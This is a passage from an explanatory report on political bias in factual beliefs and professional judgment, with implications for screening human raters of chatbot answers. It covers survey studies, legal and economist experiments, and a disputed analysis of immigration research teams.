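*Understanding factual belief polarization* (Rekker and Harteveld, 2022) used a survey from the 2021 Dutch election to separate education from political interest among ordinary voters. Respondents estimated the likelihood that human activity is the main cause of climate change. The average estimate was 37% among those most opposed to climate measures and 91% among those most in favour.

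Higher education and political interest were each associated with a wider divide when examined separately. Rekker and Harteveld then put both in one statistical model with trust in science and the press, hostility towards opponents, and personal background. The estimate for education fell to about a third of its original size and was no longer clearly different from zero. The estimate for interest fell by about half but remained significant. By these estimates, the divide between the two ends of opinion on climate measures was about 16 points wider among very interested voters than among uninterested ones, but only about 5 points wider among the highly educated than among the rest.

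Hostility mattered more than either. The divide in factual beliefs was about 35 points wider among voters who felt particularly cold towards people on the other side of the issue than among those who felt relatively warm. Rekker and Harteveld cannot tell whether hostility widens the divide or results from it.

Their results for other subjects were weaker. When voters estimated the immigrant share of the Dutch population (officially 25%), neither education nor political interest widened the divide. Even the climate result may not show bias. Someone convinced that humans are causing climate change has good reason to support measures against it, so a close match between beliefs and policy views might only show that interested people have thought the matter through.

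Researchers have often conflated political engagement with education. Steinmetz and Asbrock (2025), in *From political to democratic sophistication*, write that research on "political sophistication" lacks a coherent theory and measures the concept inconsistently, most often by knowledge of political facts. A finding that sophisticated people are more biased may therefore apply to people who follow politics closely, and many engineers and doctors do not. A company worried about the climate divide would probably learn more by asking applicants how involved they are in politics than what degrees they hold.

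### Measuring lopsided accuracy in one person

Opinion surveys can show how far apart two sides are, but they rarely show whether a person makes more mistakes in one direction than the other. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, designed a test that does. Respondents mark 20 statements, about climate and energy or about migration and security, as true or false. The researchers developed the test with 446 people in Germany and then gave the finished version to another 1,359.

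The correct answer suits the German left for half of the statements and the right for the other half. For example, the statement that Germany's greenhouse gas emissions are still increasing every year is false, which suits people on the right, who tend to be less worried about the climate. The statement that emissions per person are much lower in Germany than in China is also false, which suits the left. Because each half contains both true and false statements, a habit of answering "true" doesn't look like political bias.

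Stolp and colleagues calculate two scores:

d′ = z(share of true statements accepted) − z(share of false statements accepted)

b′ = z(accuracy on statements whose correct answer suits the right) − z(accuracy on statements whose correct answer suits the left)

The function z inverts the cumulative normal curve Φ from the first section, turning a proportion back into a score. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, higher proportions become positive, and lower ones become negative. The first score, d′, measures how well a person tells true from false, and b′ measures how lopsided their accuracy is.

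If 10 of the statements are true and 10 are false, and a respondent accepts 8 of the true ones and 2 of the false ones, then d′ = z(0.8) − z(0.2) = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. The respondent has answered 16 statements correctly. These could include 9 of the 10 whose correct answer suits the right and 7 of the 10 whose correct answer suits the left, which gives b′ = z(0.9) − z(0.7) = 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76. Another respondent with the same d′ might answer 8 of each kind correctly and so have a b′ of zero.

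If the first respondent is on the right, a b′ of 0.76 is exactly twice the tilt t in the first section's model of accuracy. This makes b′ better than the raw partisan gap for telling whether experts are less tilted or only see the truth more clearly. But if the first respondent is on the left, the same score means that respondent was more accurate on uncongenial statements.

Positive b′ scores lean right and negative scores lean left. In the first study, b′ correlated with education at −0.17, so the mistakes of more educated people leaned somewhat further left. This doesn't mean that educated people were less biased. If less educated people all scored 0.76 and more educated people all scored −0.76, the correlation would be strongly negative even though the two groups were equally lopsided. Averages of b′ can also mislead, because a group split equally between scores of 0.76 and −0.76 would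 average zero.

The absolute value |b′| measures the size of the bias regardless of its direction. In their second study, Stolp and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01 between |b′| and education (P = 0.722), with a margin of error of only about 0.05 either way because the sample was large. More educated Germans leaned further left in their mistakes on both subjects, but the size of their bias was about the same as other people's.

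Stolp and colleagues also measured political knowledge, using ten questions on current affairs, such as what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change deals with. Political knowledge had a correlation of 0.15 with |b′|, so better-informed people were a little more lopsided. This fits the Dutch and parliamentary evidence that closeness to politics matters more than schooling, although the effect is weak.

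The test has limits as a tool for screening raters. It has only 20 statements, so b′ is a noisy measure of any one person's bias. A score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a person is neutral, because the statements that suit one side may be harder. The size of a person's bias on climate had a correlation of only 0.10 with its size on migration. Noise makes true correlations look smaller and probably explains part of that low figure, but an annotator who is even-handed on one subject may not be even-handed on another.

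### Group loyalty or prior beliefs

The surveys agree that people on opposite sides hold different factual beliefs, and in some the difference grows with knowledge. In 2012 Kahan and colleagues attributed this to identity-protective reasoning, which they thought scientific knowledge makes people better at, and they later explained the gun experiment in much the same way. A worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about climate change may lose their colleagues' goodwill, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax.

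Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, pointed to a simpler possibility. People judge new evidence partly by their prior beliefs, which differ between opposing sides. As Yilmaz and Ståhl put it, analytic people tend to have more developed political beliefs, so those on opposite sides may differ more in how they react to the same information, even without any wish to protect a group.

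Suppose, for example, that a reliable study reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time. Readers see a study reporting that a policy fails. They cannot tell which kind of study it is and consider both equally likely.

One reader had given the policy an 80% chance of working. A reliable study could report failure in two ways: the policy works and the study is mistaken (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), or the policy fails and the study is right (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18), for a total of 0.26. An unreliable study reports failure with probability 0.50 whether or not the policy works. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the chance that this study is reliable is 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or 34%.

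Another reader had given the policy only a 20% chance of working. For this reader, a reliable study reports failure with probability 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74, so the chance that the study is reliable is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or 60%. The two readers disagree about the study's quality, but neither is motivated to reach a particular answer.

The same calculation for readers with firmer opinions, and for what each reader now thinks of the policy, gives these results.

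| Chance that the policy works, before the study | Chance that the study is reliable | Chance that the policy works, after the study |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22% | 89% |
| 80% | 34% | 63% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% |
| 5% | 63% | 2% |

All four readers become more doubtful about the policy. The report is 2.3 times as likely if the policy fails as if it works (0.70 against 0.30), and each reader divides the odds that the policy works by that factor. A psychologist who asked the readers only how reliable the study was would see a political divide and might take it for bias. The divide is wider between the two readers with firm opinions (22% and 63%) than between the two with moderate ones. If education or political interest makes people surer of what their side believes, the divide will widen as education or interest rises, even though everyone follows the same rule.

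The example doesn't explain where the 80% and the 20% came from. Someone may have arrived at a prior belief by ignoring unwelcome evidence for years. Kahan has argued that identity is a "third variable" that shapes both what people already believe and how they weigh new evidence. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* discusses this reply and notes that political identity and prior beliefs usually go together, so an experiment that finds a difference between liberals and conservatives cannot easily show which of the two caused it.

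### What a table task can and cannot settle

Defenders of the identity explanation can point to tasks in which people only have to report what a table shows. Someone who is certain that gun bans work has good reason to doubt a study that finds the opposite, but that belief has no bearing on which of two percentages in the study's table is larger. Yet people do better on these tasks when the correct answer suits their side, and in Stagnaro and colleagues' large sample this gap barely changed after the researchers accounted for prior beliefs.

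This is good evidence that sensible use of prior knowledge doesn't explain all partisan differences. It doesn't show that people distort the evidence on purpose or that skilled people distort it more. Participants who can't do the calculation may fall back on what they believe about guns. Those who can may do the calculation only when their first impression surprises them, as a shopper adds up a bill again only if the total seems too high. Their prior beliefs then affect their answers by determining how carefully they look.

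*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* objects that Kahan's account of the gun experiment contains no motivated reasoning. By Kahan's own definition, motivated reasoning means giving evidence more or less weight than it deserves to protect a belief, and numerate participants who calculated correctly gave the numbers the weight they deserved.

The paper also finds a gap in the account. Many numerate people worked out the skin cream problem, which threatened no political identity, so the absence of a threat can't explain why they stopped early on the gun problem. Perhaps they feared what the calculation would show. That would be a motive, but one for avoiding evidence, like choosing not to read a hostile newspaper. On this view, even a successful replication of the numeracy effect would not show whether group loyalty or something else divides people over facts.

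In Stolp and colleagues' German data, political values explained about 44% of the variation in b′, and adding party loyalty explained only another 2%. This counts against a narrow version of the identity explanation, in which people defend their party, but less against a broad one, since values can also mark membership of a group. It doesn't establish the prior-belief explanation either, because people who hold a value such as opposition to immigration may also hold many factual beliefs about immigrants.

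### A rater with good reasons for a strong opinion

The choice between these explanations matters most for raters who know a subject well. A criminologist might have read dozens of studies of a gun law and concluded, with good reason, that there is an 80% chance it works. If a chatbot then cites one new study as proof that the law fails, the criminologist doubts the study and marks the answer down, like the second reader in the table.

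If prior beliefs explain the criminologist's reaction, that reaction is an advantage. A reader who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the law works will lower it to 30% after seeing the same study, and conclude that the law probably fails. The criminologist, who started at 80%, will lower it to 63% and conclude that the law probably works. If the original 80% was well founded, the criminologist will be right in 63% of such cases and the other reader in 37%. The criminologist might look stubborn on a test made up of surprising studies, but a company that replaced them with someone with no opinion would get worse ratings.

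If group loyalty explains the reaction, the company should be less confident in the criminologist. They may be right about this law mainly because the evidence happens to agree with what their colleagues and friends believe. They could be just as dismissive of a good study on another law, or slow to change their mind when the research on this one changes. Their accuracy on claims they already agree with would be very weak evidence of how they would judge unwelcome ones.

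The two explanations lead to different predictions when a rater's well-founded prior belief conflicts with their politics. Consider a supporter of gun control who knows that the most direct studies of permitless carry found null or mixed effects. If prior knowledge guides this person's ratings, they should accept a chatbot answer that reports those results and mark down one that claims clear harm. If political loyalty guides the ratings, they should look for reasons to prefer the second answer. A company can include such items in its screening test, provided it bases the correct answers on the research and not on the candidates' opinions.

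The remedies also differ. Raters with poor prior beliefs need better information, such as a balanced summary of the research next to each item. Raters protecting their standing in a group may explain the summary away, so keeping their ratings private or paying them for accuracy might help more. Yilmaz and Ståhl offer some support for addressing motivation. In their first study, conservatives who thought more analytically accepted more mainstream science if they cared strongly about being rational, and less if they did not. However, their general finding that caring about rationality strengthens the link between analytic thinking and science beliefs did not replicate in their second study.

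Whichever explanation is right, the instructions should make clear whether raters are judging what a source shows or the truth of a claim. When raters are checking whether the chatbot correctly reported a study's numbers, prior knowledge can only hinder them.

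## Experiments with judges, economists, reviewers and politicians

A company that hires a lawyer or an economist as a rater gets someone with years of practice at one kind of judgment, which a numeracy test or a university degree doesn't measure. Researchers have tested a few professions on tasks close to their daily work while varying a politically meaningful detail that should not matter. American judges and lawyers ignored the detail, as far as the researchers could tell, but economists, scientific reviewers and politicians mostly did not.

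### Water in the desert

The Cultural Cognition Project describes an early experiment on legal judgment in which 200 members of the public acted as jurors. They watched a video of a protest and decided whether the demonstrators had threatened passers-by. Half believed the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside a clinic, and half believed they were students protesting against the ban on openly gay people in the US military. People with the same values disagreed about what the video showed if they believed they were watching different protests.

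Jurors have no legal training, so the video could not show how judges would behave. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues therefore gave two imaginary cases to 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public, and asked everyone to rule as if they were the judge.

In the first case, a law forbids people to leave "junk, or other debris" in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 large reusable water containers unattended in the desert on the Mexican border, intending to refill them. Participants had to decide whether this counted as depositing junk or debris. Half read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people crossing the border illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who would drink it themselves while building a border fence.

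The wording of the law is ambiguous, and neither ruling is clearly correct. But who put a container there does not affect whether it is debris, so a participant's ruling should not depend on which version they read. The researchers can therefore measure bias without deciding which ruling is correct, by looking at how far people's rulings change between the versions in the direction of their politics.

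Kahan and his co-authors grouped people by the worldviews used in the 2012 climate survey. They expected hierarchical individualists to be harder on the aid workers and egalitarian communitarians to be harder on the fence builders. The table gives the percentage who found that the defendants had broken the law.

| Group | Worldview | Aid workers | Construction workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Hierarchical individualist | 77% | 41% |
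| Public | Egalitarian communitarian | 52% | 74% |
| Law students | Hierarchical individualist | 63% | 36% |
| Law students | Egalitarian communitarian | 43% | 32% |
| Lawyers | Hierarchical individualist | 40% | 33% |
| Lawyers | Egalitarian communitarian | 33% | 25% |

Among the public, hierarchical individualists were 36 points harder on the aid workers than on the construction workers, and egalitarian communitarians were 22 points harder on the construction workers. The average of the two, 29 points, measures how far politics shifted the rulings. For law students the average is 8 points, because one group shifted 27 points in the expected direction and the other shifted 11 points in the opposite direction. For lawyers it is roughly zero, because both groups were slightly harder on the aid workers. Judges of both worldviews also differed only a little between the versions, and not in the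 pattern their politics would predict.

In the second case, a police officer had leaked confidential information about a job applicant to a family planning centre, and claimed not to have known that this was illegal. In one version, the centre gave out free information on birth control and abortion services, and the applicant secretly belonged to an anti-abortion group. In the other, the centre counselled women against abortion, and the applicant secretly belonged to a pro-choice group. This time the researchers compared egalitarian individualists, who tend to support abortion rights, with hierarchical communitarians, who tend to oppose them. When the officer had helped the anti-abortion centre, 86% of egalitarian individualist students found a violation, compared with 63% of hierarchical communitarian students. When the officer had helped the centre that gave out information on abortion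 services, the figures were 65% and 78%.

Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the political effect in each case. The next table gives their estimates in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

| Group | Water containers | Leaked information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 (±9) | 16 (±9) | 22 (±6) |
| Law students | 8 (±20) | 15 (±18) | 12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | −1 (±22) | 5 (±19) | 2 (±14) |
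| Judges | −6 (±20) | −5 (±14) | −5 (±12) |

The judges were less affected than the public, by 27 points (±14), and so were the lawyers, by 20 points (±16). Judges may still have a small political bias in the expected direction, since the margin of error for them runs from −17 to +7 points. The researchers calculate that their data are about 20 times as likely if judges have no bias as if they have a 10-point bias, but only 2.7 times as likely as if they have a 5-point bias. For lawyers, the data fit a bias of zero and a bias of 5 points equally well.

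Law students' estimated bias was about half the public's 22 points, with a margin of error that includes both zero and 22. The result is therefore less certain than the paper's abstract suggests when it describes their bias as only modestly weaker than the public's.

### Protection that stopped at the law

The same participants rated how much risk global warming, marijuana legalisation and other things pose to society. Judges, lawyers and students were all divided by worldview, and experience as a lawyer or judge made no meaningful difference to the divide. A judge could therefore rule on the water containers without regard to politics and still be as partisan about climate change as anyone else.

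Of the possibilities Kahan and colleagues had considered in advance, the results best fit the idea that professional training protects people from identity-protective reasoning only in the kind of judgment they trained for. If legal training made people impartial in general, judges and lawyers should have agreed about the climate too, but they didn't. Judges should also have done better than lawyers if impartiality came from the experience of judging, but the difference between them was small and uncertain (8 points, ±19).

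Their explanation is that experts learn to recognise patterns. A strong chess player sees at a glance that a position resembles others that turned out well, and an experienced doctor quickly forms a short list of likely diseases before ordering tests. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called the equivalent skill in lawyers "situation sense". A lawyer who reads about the leaked information recognises the familiar question of whether ignorance of the law is an excuse and attends to the facts that bear on it, which do not include the politics of the family planning centre.

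General reasoning skill would not explain the result as easily. An earlier sample of 250 state judges averaged 1.23 on a short test of problems with tempting wrong answers, compared with about 0.65 for the public. If reasoning skill made people more partisan on every task, judges should have been worse than the public at ignoring the defendants' politics.

Still, the two cases may have been easy ones for lawyers. Between 82% and 95% of lawyers found a violation in the second case, whatever their worldview and whichever version they read. When nearly all lawyers give the same answer, their answers can't differ much by politics. Training may produce that agreement, but these cases don't show how lawyers would judge questions on which they have no settled habit.

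An older experiment suggests that judges' protection from political bias can be narrow even within a courtroom. As Kahan and colleagues recount, Redding and Reppucci (1999) gave judges and law students social science research on whether the death penalty deters crime. Politics was related to whether the students, but not the judges, would admit such research as evidence. But in both groups, politics was related to whether they would treat the research as decisive in ruling on whether the death penalty is constitutional.

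Kahan and his co-authors reply that the constitutional ruling depends partly on moral judgments the law requires, and that a judge may reasonably weigh a new study against others already read. Both points are fair, so the second finding doesn't prove bias. But it does mean that a judge's neutrality about whether to admit a study is poor evidence of neutrality about how much the study proves, which is the kind of judgment a rater of chatbot answers has to make.

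The paper also reviews experiments in which Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) gave judges the same kind of case with either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic party. For example, bankruptcy judges were less willing to cancel a student's credit card debt if the student had spent the money on a spring break holiday than on visiting a mother with cancer. Liberal and conservative judges reacted alike. Kahan and his co-authors argue that some of these details were legally relevant, since the student's reasons for borrowing bear on whether there was fraud. If they weren't relevant, sympathy swayed the judges even though training had kept them from dividing by politics.

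### Economists and the names on statements

Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, found a less reassuring pattern among economists. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries, most of them academics with doctorates, to rate 15 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered topics such as globalisation, intellectual property and research methods, and most came from prominent mainstream economists.

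Everyone read the same words, but the researchers randomly varied the name attached to them. Some participants saw the name of a mainstream economist, and others saw the name of a scholar further from the mainstream, often on the left. A separate group saw no names. The researchers also gave each scholar's university and the title of a publication, such as *Rethinking Marxism*, to make the scholar's outlook clear to anyone who did not recognise the name.

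The average agreement rating was 3.6 for statements under a mainstream name. It was 0.26 points lower under a less mainstream name, as if about one economist in four had moved down one step on the scale, and 0.41 points lower with no name. These differences equal 0.22 and 0.35 standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings typically vary. The less mainstream name lowered agreement with 12 of the 15 statements, and removing the name lowered agreement with all of them. Yet 82% of the same economists said that people should reject a claim only on the basis of its substance.

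The experiment mixes the effects of ideology and authority. Participants may agree more with a statement attributed to a mainstream economist because they share that economist's views or because the economist is eminent. If they had objected only to the less mainstream scholars' ideology, they should have agreed more with unattributed statements than with statements attributed to those scholars. On average they agreed less, which suggests that any distinguished name increases agreement. However, the group that saw no names had also read a note explaining that names were omitted so that people would judge the content alone, which may have made them stricter.

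Javdani and Chang tried to separate the two by looking at participants' own politics. The next table shows the change in agreement, in standard deviations, compared with when participants saw a mainstream name.

| Economist's own position | Less mainstream name | No name |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| Left | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| Centre | −0.28 | −0.40 |
| Right | −0.32 | −0.34 |
| Far right | −0.36 | −0.39 |

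The less mainstream name lowered agreement more the further right the economist stood, while the effect of removing the name showed no reliable political pattern. Javdani and Chang conclude that ideology probably drives the first effect and authority the second. The results for macroeconomists offer some further support for this conclusion. Among them, a less mainstream name lowered agreement by 0.33 standard deviations and no name by only 0.20, so they agreed more with an anonymous statement than with one attributed to a critic of their field. Among economists who study development and innovation, the less mainstream name had the smaller effect, lowering agreement by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.50 for no name.

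A scholar's name can also be legitimate evidence, because someone who has found that scholar's earlier work unreliable has reason to doubt the next claim. Economists on the right may sincerely believe that Marxists' work is unreliable. That belief could be wrong even if they reason from it without bias, like the readers with different prior beliefs in the previous section. Javdani and Chang reply that there is no objective measure of which of these scholars is more credible.

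Comparing specialists with other economists is a better test, because specialists should have firmer opinions about statements in their own field and so need the name less. Specialists were more confident in their ratings than other economists, by 0.12 standard deviations, but changing or removing the name affected them about as much. This counts against the idea that economists sensibly used names to fill gaps in their knowledge. However, the researchers identified specialists only by their broad area of research, and someone who studies labour markets may know little about the particular point in a statement.

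The experiment also had a low response rate of roughly 15%, though the true rate was probably higher because many of the invited addresses belonged to people who weren't economists. Many of the statements involve values or interpretation, so the researchers could not mark anyone right or wrong. The results therefore do not measure economists' accuracy on contested empirical claims or give a partisan gap. They do show that professional training didn't teach economists to do what most of them said they should do.

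Javdani and Chang ran the same experiment with 2,735 economics students in ten countries. In *Manufacturing 'Economics' Minds* (Javdani and Chang, 2025), they report that a less mainstream name lowered agreement by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and that the effect was more than twice as large among doctoral students as among undergraduates and master's students. This is the opposite of the pattern in law, where the more experienced groups appeared less biased. Javdani and Chang suggest that longer exposure to mainstream ideas strengthens the bias, or that students who dislike those ideas don't go on to a doctorate. A simpler possibility is that doctoral students know who the scholars are, while a name that undergraduates don't recognize can't affect their answers much, even with a book title beside it.

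### Reviewers and politicians

Much like raters, journal peer reviewers read a claim with its evidence and judge how good it is. In *Publish or Politic*, Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz (1975) asked research psychologists to review a manuscript comparing the mental health of left-wing student activists with that of other students. The methods were the same in every copy, but the activists came out healthier in some and less healthy in others. The more liberal reviewers considered the manuscript more publishable, and its statistics more adequate, when the activists came out healthier. The less liberal reviewers showed no significant bias in either direction.

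Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud (2022), in *Ideological biases in research evaluations?*, ran a similar experiment in Norway. They asked researchers to evaluate an invented study of relations between a country's majority and its minorities. Some researchers read that the study supported the theory that contact between groups improves relations, which fits left-liberal views, while others read that it supported the theory that contact leads to conflict. The researchers rated the study's design more favourably when it supported the first theory, although the design was the same. They showed no similar difference when they evaluated a study on a topic without political meaning.

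Prior beliefs could explain part of this if most earlier research supports the contact theory. But that explanation is strongest when readers can't see how a study was done, and these reviewers could examine the design. The Norwegian result is also an average over a profession that leans left, so it reflects the profession's overall lean as well as each reviewer's own bias. Sending every manuscript to three such reviewers would not remove the bias, because all three would probably lean the same way.

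Politicians also read evidence as part of their job. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave 954 Danish politicians figures comparing public and private service providers. Like the gun-ban table, these figures had a correct reading, which could support or conflict with a politician's view of private provision. Politicians were more likely to misread figures that conflicted with their attitudes. The researchers had expected more evidence to weaken this effect, but it made politicians rely on their attitudes more.

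Politicians' misreading of a table is stronger evidence of bias than their divided answers about the climate. Those answers may be partly strategic, but a politician gains nothing with voters by misreading a table.

### What the protected professionals had

All these results could fit the hypothesis that training protects people from bias when their task has shared rules about what is relevant, when they have practised it many times, and when someone tells them about their mistakes. Lawyers learn which facts count under a statute and lose arguments if they rely on the wrong ones. Higher courts can overturn a judge's ruling and must give reasons when they do. The table applies the hypothesis to each task.

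| Task | Shared rules | Correction of mistakes | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges and lawyers interpreting a statute | Strong | Frequent | None detected |
| Law students interpreting a statute | Partly learned | Limited so far | Uncertain, perhaps half the public's |
| Judges rating climate risk | None | None | Similar to the public's |
| Economists rating broad statements | Weak | Rare | Clear effect of names, partly authority |
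| Researchers reviewing a manuscript | Moderate | Rare | Present in both experiments |
| Politicians reading service data | Simple arithmetic | Rare | Present |

The hypothesis came after most of the results, so their agreement with it is a weak test. All the evidence of protection comes from one profession, and mostly from a single experiment with two cases. No experiment in the table varied only the amount of correction. Judges may also differ from economists in that their profession treats impartiality as a duty, and people who dislike that duty may not become judges.

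The reviewers are the hardest case to explain, because scientists share rules about what makes a good study and many of them review manuscripts for decades. If training protects judges but not reviewers, much of the difference is probably due to whether their mistakes are corrected. A reviewer who unfairly rejects a paper rarely hears about it again, and no higher body reviews the decision.

This also limits how far the judges' result extends to other experts. Kahan and colleagues suggest that the result gives some reason to doubt that climate scientists' politics distort their findings, since scientists also have trained judgment in their own field, but they say studies of the scientists themselves would be stronger evidence. The reviewer experiments did study scientists, though not climate scientists, and their results count against Kahan and colleagues' suggestion.

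### Whether rating AI answers is such a task

Some rating tasks resemble legal work. A rater might check whether a chatbot correctly reported RAND's finding that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides. The company can write a rule, such as that an answer must not change "may reduce" to "reduces". It can give raters hundreds of such items, and a supervisor can check any disputed rating against the source. If the hypothesis is right, raters who do this for months should learn to ignore which side the finding helps, whatever profession they came from.

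Choosing the better of two replies about gun control is much less like legal work. The replies may differ in accuracy, tone, completeness and emphasis, and reasonable raters can weigh these differently. A rater who prefers the reply closer to their own views can nearly always find an acceptable reason for it, much like an economist rating a broad statement or a reviewer who finds the statistics weak only when they dislike the conclusion.

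Companies can correct raters' mistakes only if they know what they are. If a company instead tells raters when they disagree with the majority, it may teach them the majority's politics. Suppose 80% of raters are on the left and 20% are on the right, and that on a set of difficult items, raters choose the correct answer 60% of the time when it suits their politics and 40% when it doesn't. When the correct answer suits the right, only 44% of raters will choose it (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60%). The majority will then be wrong, and the feedback will push raters who chose the correct answer toward the wrong one.

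Judges were as divided as everyone else on questions outside the law, so hiring them to rate answers about the climate would not reduce bias. Lawyers may be a good choice for rating a chatbot's reading of a statute, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer them for questions about immigration or guns.

A company could test whether its own training works by copying the design of the water-container case. It would write an answer summarising an invented study of a gun law, and the study would have a definite flaw, such as a missing comparison group. Half the raters would read that crime fell under the law and half that it rose, with all other wording identical, and all would mark whether the answer mentions the flaw. If supporters and opponents of gun control mark the two versions differently in the direction of their politics, the training has not protected them from political bias. With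 about 400 raters and marks split fairly evenly, the company could measure the difference to within about 10 percentage points. It could then repeat the test to compare raters who have had months of correction with new recruits, which none of these experiments did.

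## Records of experts at work and the political make-up of expert groups

The economists and reviewers in the experiments judged other people's statements and manuscripts. Researchers make many more decisions, such as what to measure, which countries to include and when to stop. If those decisions follow their politics, published research could lean to one side, and so could the experts who learned from it and any answer key they write. A study from January 2026 reported that this happens in immigration research, but a reanalysis soon disputed the result. Forecasting provides a cleaner record of expert judgment, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened.

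### Seventy-one teams with the same data

The 2026 study used data from an earlier experiment by Nate Breznau and two colleagues. They had recruited 158 researchers, mostly sociologists and political scientists, who worked in 71 teams. Each team tested whether immigration reduces public support for government programmes such as health care, housing and unemployment benefits. The teams first reproduced a study of 17 European countries that had found no effect, then extended it in whatever way they thought best, using the same surveys and immigration figures.

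The teams submitted 1,253 statistical models. The organisers converted each result into the change in the probability that a person supports the programmes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. A tenth of the estimates were below −0.071, a drop in support of about seven percentage points, and a tenth were above 0.052, a rise of about five.

Before analysing the data, the researchers rated how immigration laws should change, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed). In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used these answers to sort the teams. They classed a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members chose 5 or 6. They classed any other team as anti-immigration if at least one member chose 1 or 2. The last two columns of the table give the share of each group's estimates that were statistically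 significant and fell in the lowest or highest tenth.

| Teams | Number of teams | Average estimate | Lowest tenth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 0.014 | 2.8% | 5.9% |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | 11.9% | 3.7% |

The averages are in the order that the teams' politics would predict, but they are close together. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for team size, statistical skill, experience with the topic and academic discipline, pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.085 higher than anti-immigration teams' estimates, with a standard error of 0.031 (a 95% margin of about ±0.06). That gap is more than two thirds of the distance between −0.071 and 0.052.

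Borjas and Breznau attribute most of the gap to five choices that each team had to make:

- whether to combine the questions about different programmes into one score;
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants in a country or by net arrivals;
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the fact that people surveyed in the same country and year resemble each other;
- whether to include every available country;
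- whether to add the 2016 survey.

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices, and Borjas and Breznau averaged all the estimates from each combination. Anti-immigration teams tended to choose combinations with lower averages than pro-immigration teams did. The difference was 0.058, which is 68% of the 0.085 gap. This calculation is partly circular, because if only one team used a combination, the average for that combination is just the team's own result.

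If the gap is real, researchers' prior beliefs do not explain it. The teams had also said whether they expected immigration to reduce support for the programmes, and controlling for their answers changed the gap only from 0.085 to 0.084. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers may stop looking once they find a result that makes an appealing story, as numerate participants may have done in the gun experiment.

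### How adding a control can create an association

Borjas and Breznau also report the unadjusted gap in their *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. With each team counted equally, it was 0.05, with a margin of about ±0.06, so it could have been zero. Adjusting for discipline alone raised it to 0.10. The statistical case therefore depends on whether it was right to adjust for discipline.

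An adjustment, or control, can reveal a gap that does not appear in the raw averages. The next table shows the average estimates of 40 imaginary teams from two academic fields.

| | Field A | Field B | Both fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration teams | −0.01 (15 teams) | 0.07 (5 teams) | 0.01 |
| Other teams | −0.05 (5 teams) | 0.03 (15 teams) | 0.01 |

Within each field, pro-immigration teams' estimates are 0.04 higher than other teams', but the overall averages are the same. Statisticians call this suppression, and it happens here because most pro-immigration teams work in Field A, where estimates are lower whatever a team's politics.

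Whether 0.04 or zero is the better answer depends on why the fields differ. If Field A just teaches methods that produce lower estimates, comparing teams within a field is reasonable. But if people choose a field because of their politics and then learn its methods, politics affects their results partly through the field, and adjusting for field removes that part of the effect. With only a few teams in some cells, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

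Controls can hide an association too. Breznau and his colleagues had concluded from the same experiment that researchers' characteristics did not explain the teams' results, but their model adjusted for the teams' design choices. Borjas and Breznau now consider that adjustment a mistake, because if politics affects results through design choices, comparing teams with the same design will miss the effect. Their reasoning is right, but it also applies to their own control. Researchers need to justify a control by explaining what causes what, not by showing that an association appears or disappears when they add it.

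### The reanalysis and the reply

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the published numbers but concluded that they depend on how Borjas and Breznau coded the teams' disciplines. The coding put each of four teams in a category of its own. The statistical model adjusts for each category separately, so it can fit a team that is alone in its category perfectly, whatever the team's politics, and that team has no influence on the estimated effect of politics. The model in effect excluded 80 estimates from these teams, and those estimates went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding so that the four teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

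They also objected that Borjas and Breznau had calculated the outcome and weighted the models differently from Breznau's earlier paper. When they used the earlier paper's methods, they again could not distinguish the effect from zero. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026), quotes their comment at length. Of the 84 models Auspurg and Brüderl estimated, only Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants of it showed a significant effect of politics.

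Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that their conclusions need no correction and that the claim of a coding error is "simply false". Sorting teams into narrow categories is a choice and not necessarily an error. Their supplement also reports two other ways of coding discipline. The gap is 0.068 (±0.055) using only the lead researcher's discipline and 0.080 (±0.063) using every combination of disciplines. Using every combination does little to answer the objection, since 28 categories for 71 teams probably leave even more teams alone in a category. The lead-researcher coding is a better answer because it uses far fewer categories.

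In a preprint of their reply, Breznau and Borjas note that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found none of them robust. They take this as a sign that these critics may be biased themselves. This is weak evidence, because people usually choose to check studies they already doubt. It also has no bearing on whether the four teams should count.

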